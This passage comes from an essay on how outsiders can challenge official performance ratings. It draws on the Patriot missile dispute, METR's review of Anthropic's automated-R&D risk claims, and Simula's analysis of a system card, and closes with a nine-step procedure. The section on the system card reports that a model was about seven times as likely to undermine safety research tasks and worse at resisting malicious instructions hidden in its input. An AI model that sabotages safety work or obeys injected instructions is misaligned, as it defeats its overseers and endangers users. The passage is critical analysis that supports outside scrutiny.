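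Two Raytheon engineers, Stein and Kantelis, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman made a better objection in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"* (1999). They argued that under Lewis and Postol's rules a Patriot could hardly ever be rated a success. They accepted eight of the failure ratings because there was extensive damage on the ground. Four more ratings rested mainly on clear misses. The remaining 17 rested on weaker evidence, which in 12 cases was flashes that they thought could come from a heavy object hitting the ground at high speed without exploding.

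The classification by Stein's group understates the role of the clear misses. In the table by Sullivan and colleagues, ten engagements show only clear misses, but Stein's group put two of these under flashes. Moving them raises the number of better supported failures from 12 to 14. That is still fewer than 18, so there is a contradiction with the Army's total only if at least some of the flashes were exploding warheads.

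Sullivan's panel thought they were, partly because the Army had reported very few duds. Stein's group replied that the Army had counted only duds found largely intact. They also cited Scud debris containing Patriot fragments from two engagements that looked like clear misses on film. Outsiders could not check this against the Army's scores because those remained classified.

Israeli evidence makes it likely that the critics were right about the Patriot's poor performance, but it doesn't establish that Patriots destroyed no warheads. Israeli officials, who searched the ground more quickly and thoroughly, credited the Patriot with destroying about one warhead over Israel, while the Army's 40% success rate there implies about six. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to compare the films with the classified data. The Pentagon declined, saying another review would not add much.

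### A survey with a floor of "less than 50%"

Postol had to work around the Army's secrecy, whereas Anthropic sent METR unpublished material for its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

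Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the range on most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so the tests could no longer rule the ability out. The verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

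Somebody who put the chance at 1% therefore had to choose the same answer as somebody who put it at 49%. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but the answers to this question could not show that, whatever the staff believed.

At first, 11 of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become less optimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was that 15 people answered below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

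Asking people whether they have misunderstood a question is reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so it could not discover whether any of the other 11 people had misread the question too. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

METR also criticised the wording. Respondents read on the form that the survey would help to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can judge such things accurately even without these cues. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The trial suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff were unreliable, but not that the staff underrated Opus 4.6, because the programmers' mistake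 was to overrate AI.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. An AI that could run every experiment while people chose the research direction would not have fully replaced them, but it might speed up AI progress enormously. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

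METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Judging a rating separately from the evidence for it is useful because a developer that reaches a correct rating on poor evidence may use the same method on a model for which it gives the wrong rating.

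METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April 2026. One assessed the risk report as it stood. The other dropped one significant criticism and one minor one because METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to disclose the missing direct answer and to say that the improvements in the question were "modest". Anyone who relies on the milder version should check that the risk report includes both revisions.

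Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. It removed nothing, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR published serious criticisms, but a veto still gives a reviewer a reason to be cautious. METR wants companies to have only the right to remove sensitive details in future reviews.

### Results that nobody outside can repeat

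Most readers have only the published system card. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied what these readers can do with the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models.

They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's own test software or unpublished methods, and others on very large amounts of computing or settings that customers cannot use. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user, so an outsider who gets a lower score than Anthropic may have measured the safeguard's effect. For a time, outsiders could not run any tests because Anthropic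 had shut down both models for all users after a US government order.

A result that outsiders cannot repeat may still be correct, but readers have to take it on trust, and anyone who wants to contest the rating has to look for another way to do so. Simula found similar practices at the other companies. Anthropic disclosed more than they did about comparisons with rival models and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, though it had once disclosed more about the leaked questions.

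Simula's most serious criticism was that Anthropic had reported Mythos 5's setbacks quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula could make this criticism without access to the models because the setbacks were in the card itself. According to the card, the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. The model was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. The criticism is a strong challenge to the inference from results to verdict, although "seven times" means little without the starting rate, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is very different from a rise from 10% to 70%.

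### Fighting a number with a number

A critic who produces a rival figure, or counter-number, may correct the official one, but may also reinforce the idea that only people with a number deserve a hearing. Researchers and activists have long disagreed about this. In 2014 Isabelle Bruno, Emmanuel Didier and Tommaso Vitale named the use of statistics against the authorities "statactivism" and defended it as a way to expose official figures and make neglected problems visible.

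Critics have a strong practical reason to produce their own numbers when an institution acts on a number. If the coupling company ships whenever the rate is below 2%, a fitter who describes cold hands will not stop the shipment, but a recalculated rate above the limit might. In the Patriot dispute, the Army redid its analysis after congressional staff began to investigate it. But outsiders cannot take all the credit for the falling figures, because the Army had already lowered its figure to 69% before Postol published.

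People who argue over the right number risk accepting that a number should decide. When New York's mayor and his rivals argued over what belonged in the formula for security grants, they all helped to make the formula matter more. Contesting a rating with other numbers also favours critics with money and training. Lewis and Postol spent years on their films, which a filling station owner cannot do.

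A number used to contest a rating can also be misused. GAO found strong evidence of a kill in 9% of engagements, but concluded that nobody could say conclusively how well the Patriot had performed. The House committee wrote that a strong case could be made that Patriots had hit only 9% of the warheads. It added that the true share might be higher, but a reader who remembers only the 9% would be replacing the original overconfident success rate with another one.

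Both sides have a point, and the risk depends on how the critic uses the figure. Lewis and Postol's comparison of 28 failures with 18 was useful because it showed that something was wrong with the Army's total, even to readers who did not accept that the true success rate was zero. A range can do this too, and "Between 9% and 59%, depending on what you accept as proof" would have been a much better headline than either number alone.

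### A procedure for challenging a rating

The steps below start with the ones that need the least access and money. The station owner may be able to stop after the second step.

1. Write down the exact claim and the decision that depends on it. Here it is that fewer than 2% of the couplings fail, so the company can ship them to cold regions.
2. Accept every figure for the moment, and ask whether the verdict follows. A rate pooled over four conditions does not support a decision about one of them.
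3. Check the arithmetic, the comparisons and the summary against the detailed results. This requires only the published report.
4. Find out how the testers classified doubtful cases, and recalculate the rating with all of them as successes and then as failures. In the coupling report, the two slight leaks are enough to change the verdict.
5. Ask for the smallest piece of missing information that would settle the question. The Army could have released its score for each Scud without its radar data. A narrow request is harder to refuse on grounds of secrecy or cost.
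6. If the organisation refuses, look for evidence that it does not control, and work out beforehand what that evidence could show. If 5% of couplings leak in the cold, ten couplings tested in January have a 60% chance of showing no leak at all, so the owner would need to test more or join with other stations.
7. Publish any counter-number with its scoring rule, its range and its weakest assumption, and describe in words what it leaves out.
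8. State whether the rating is wrong, lacks enough evidence or is impossible to check. These are different complaints, and the organisation can answer the second by producing better evidence for the same verdict.
9. Send the challenge to the organisation first, with a date for its reply and no right of veto, and then to somebody who can change the decision. For the station owner, that may be the fire inspector or the company that insures her pumps.
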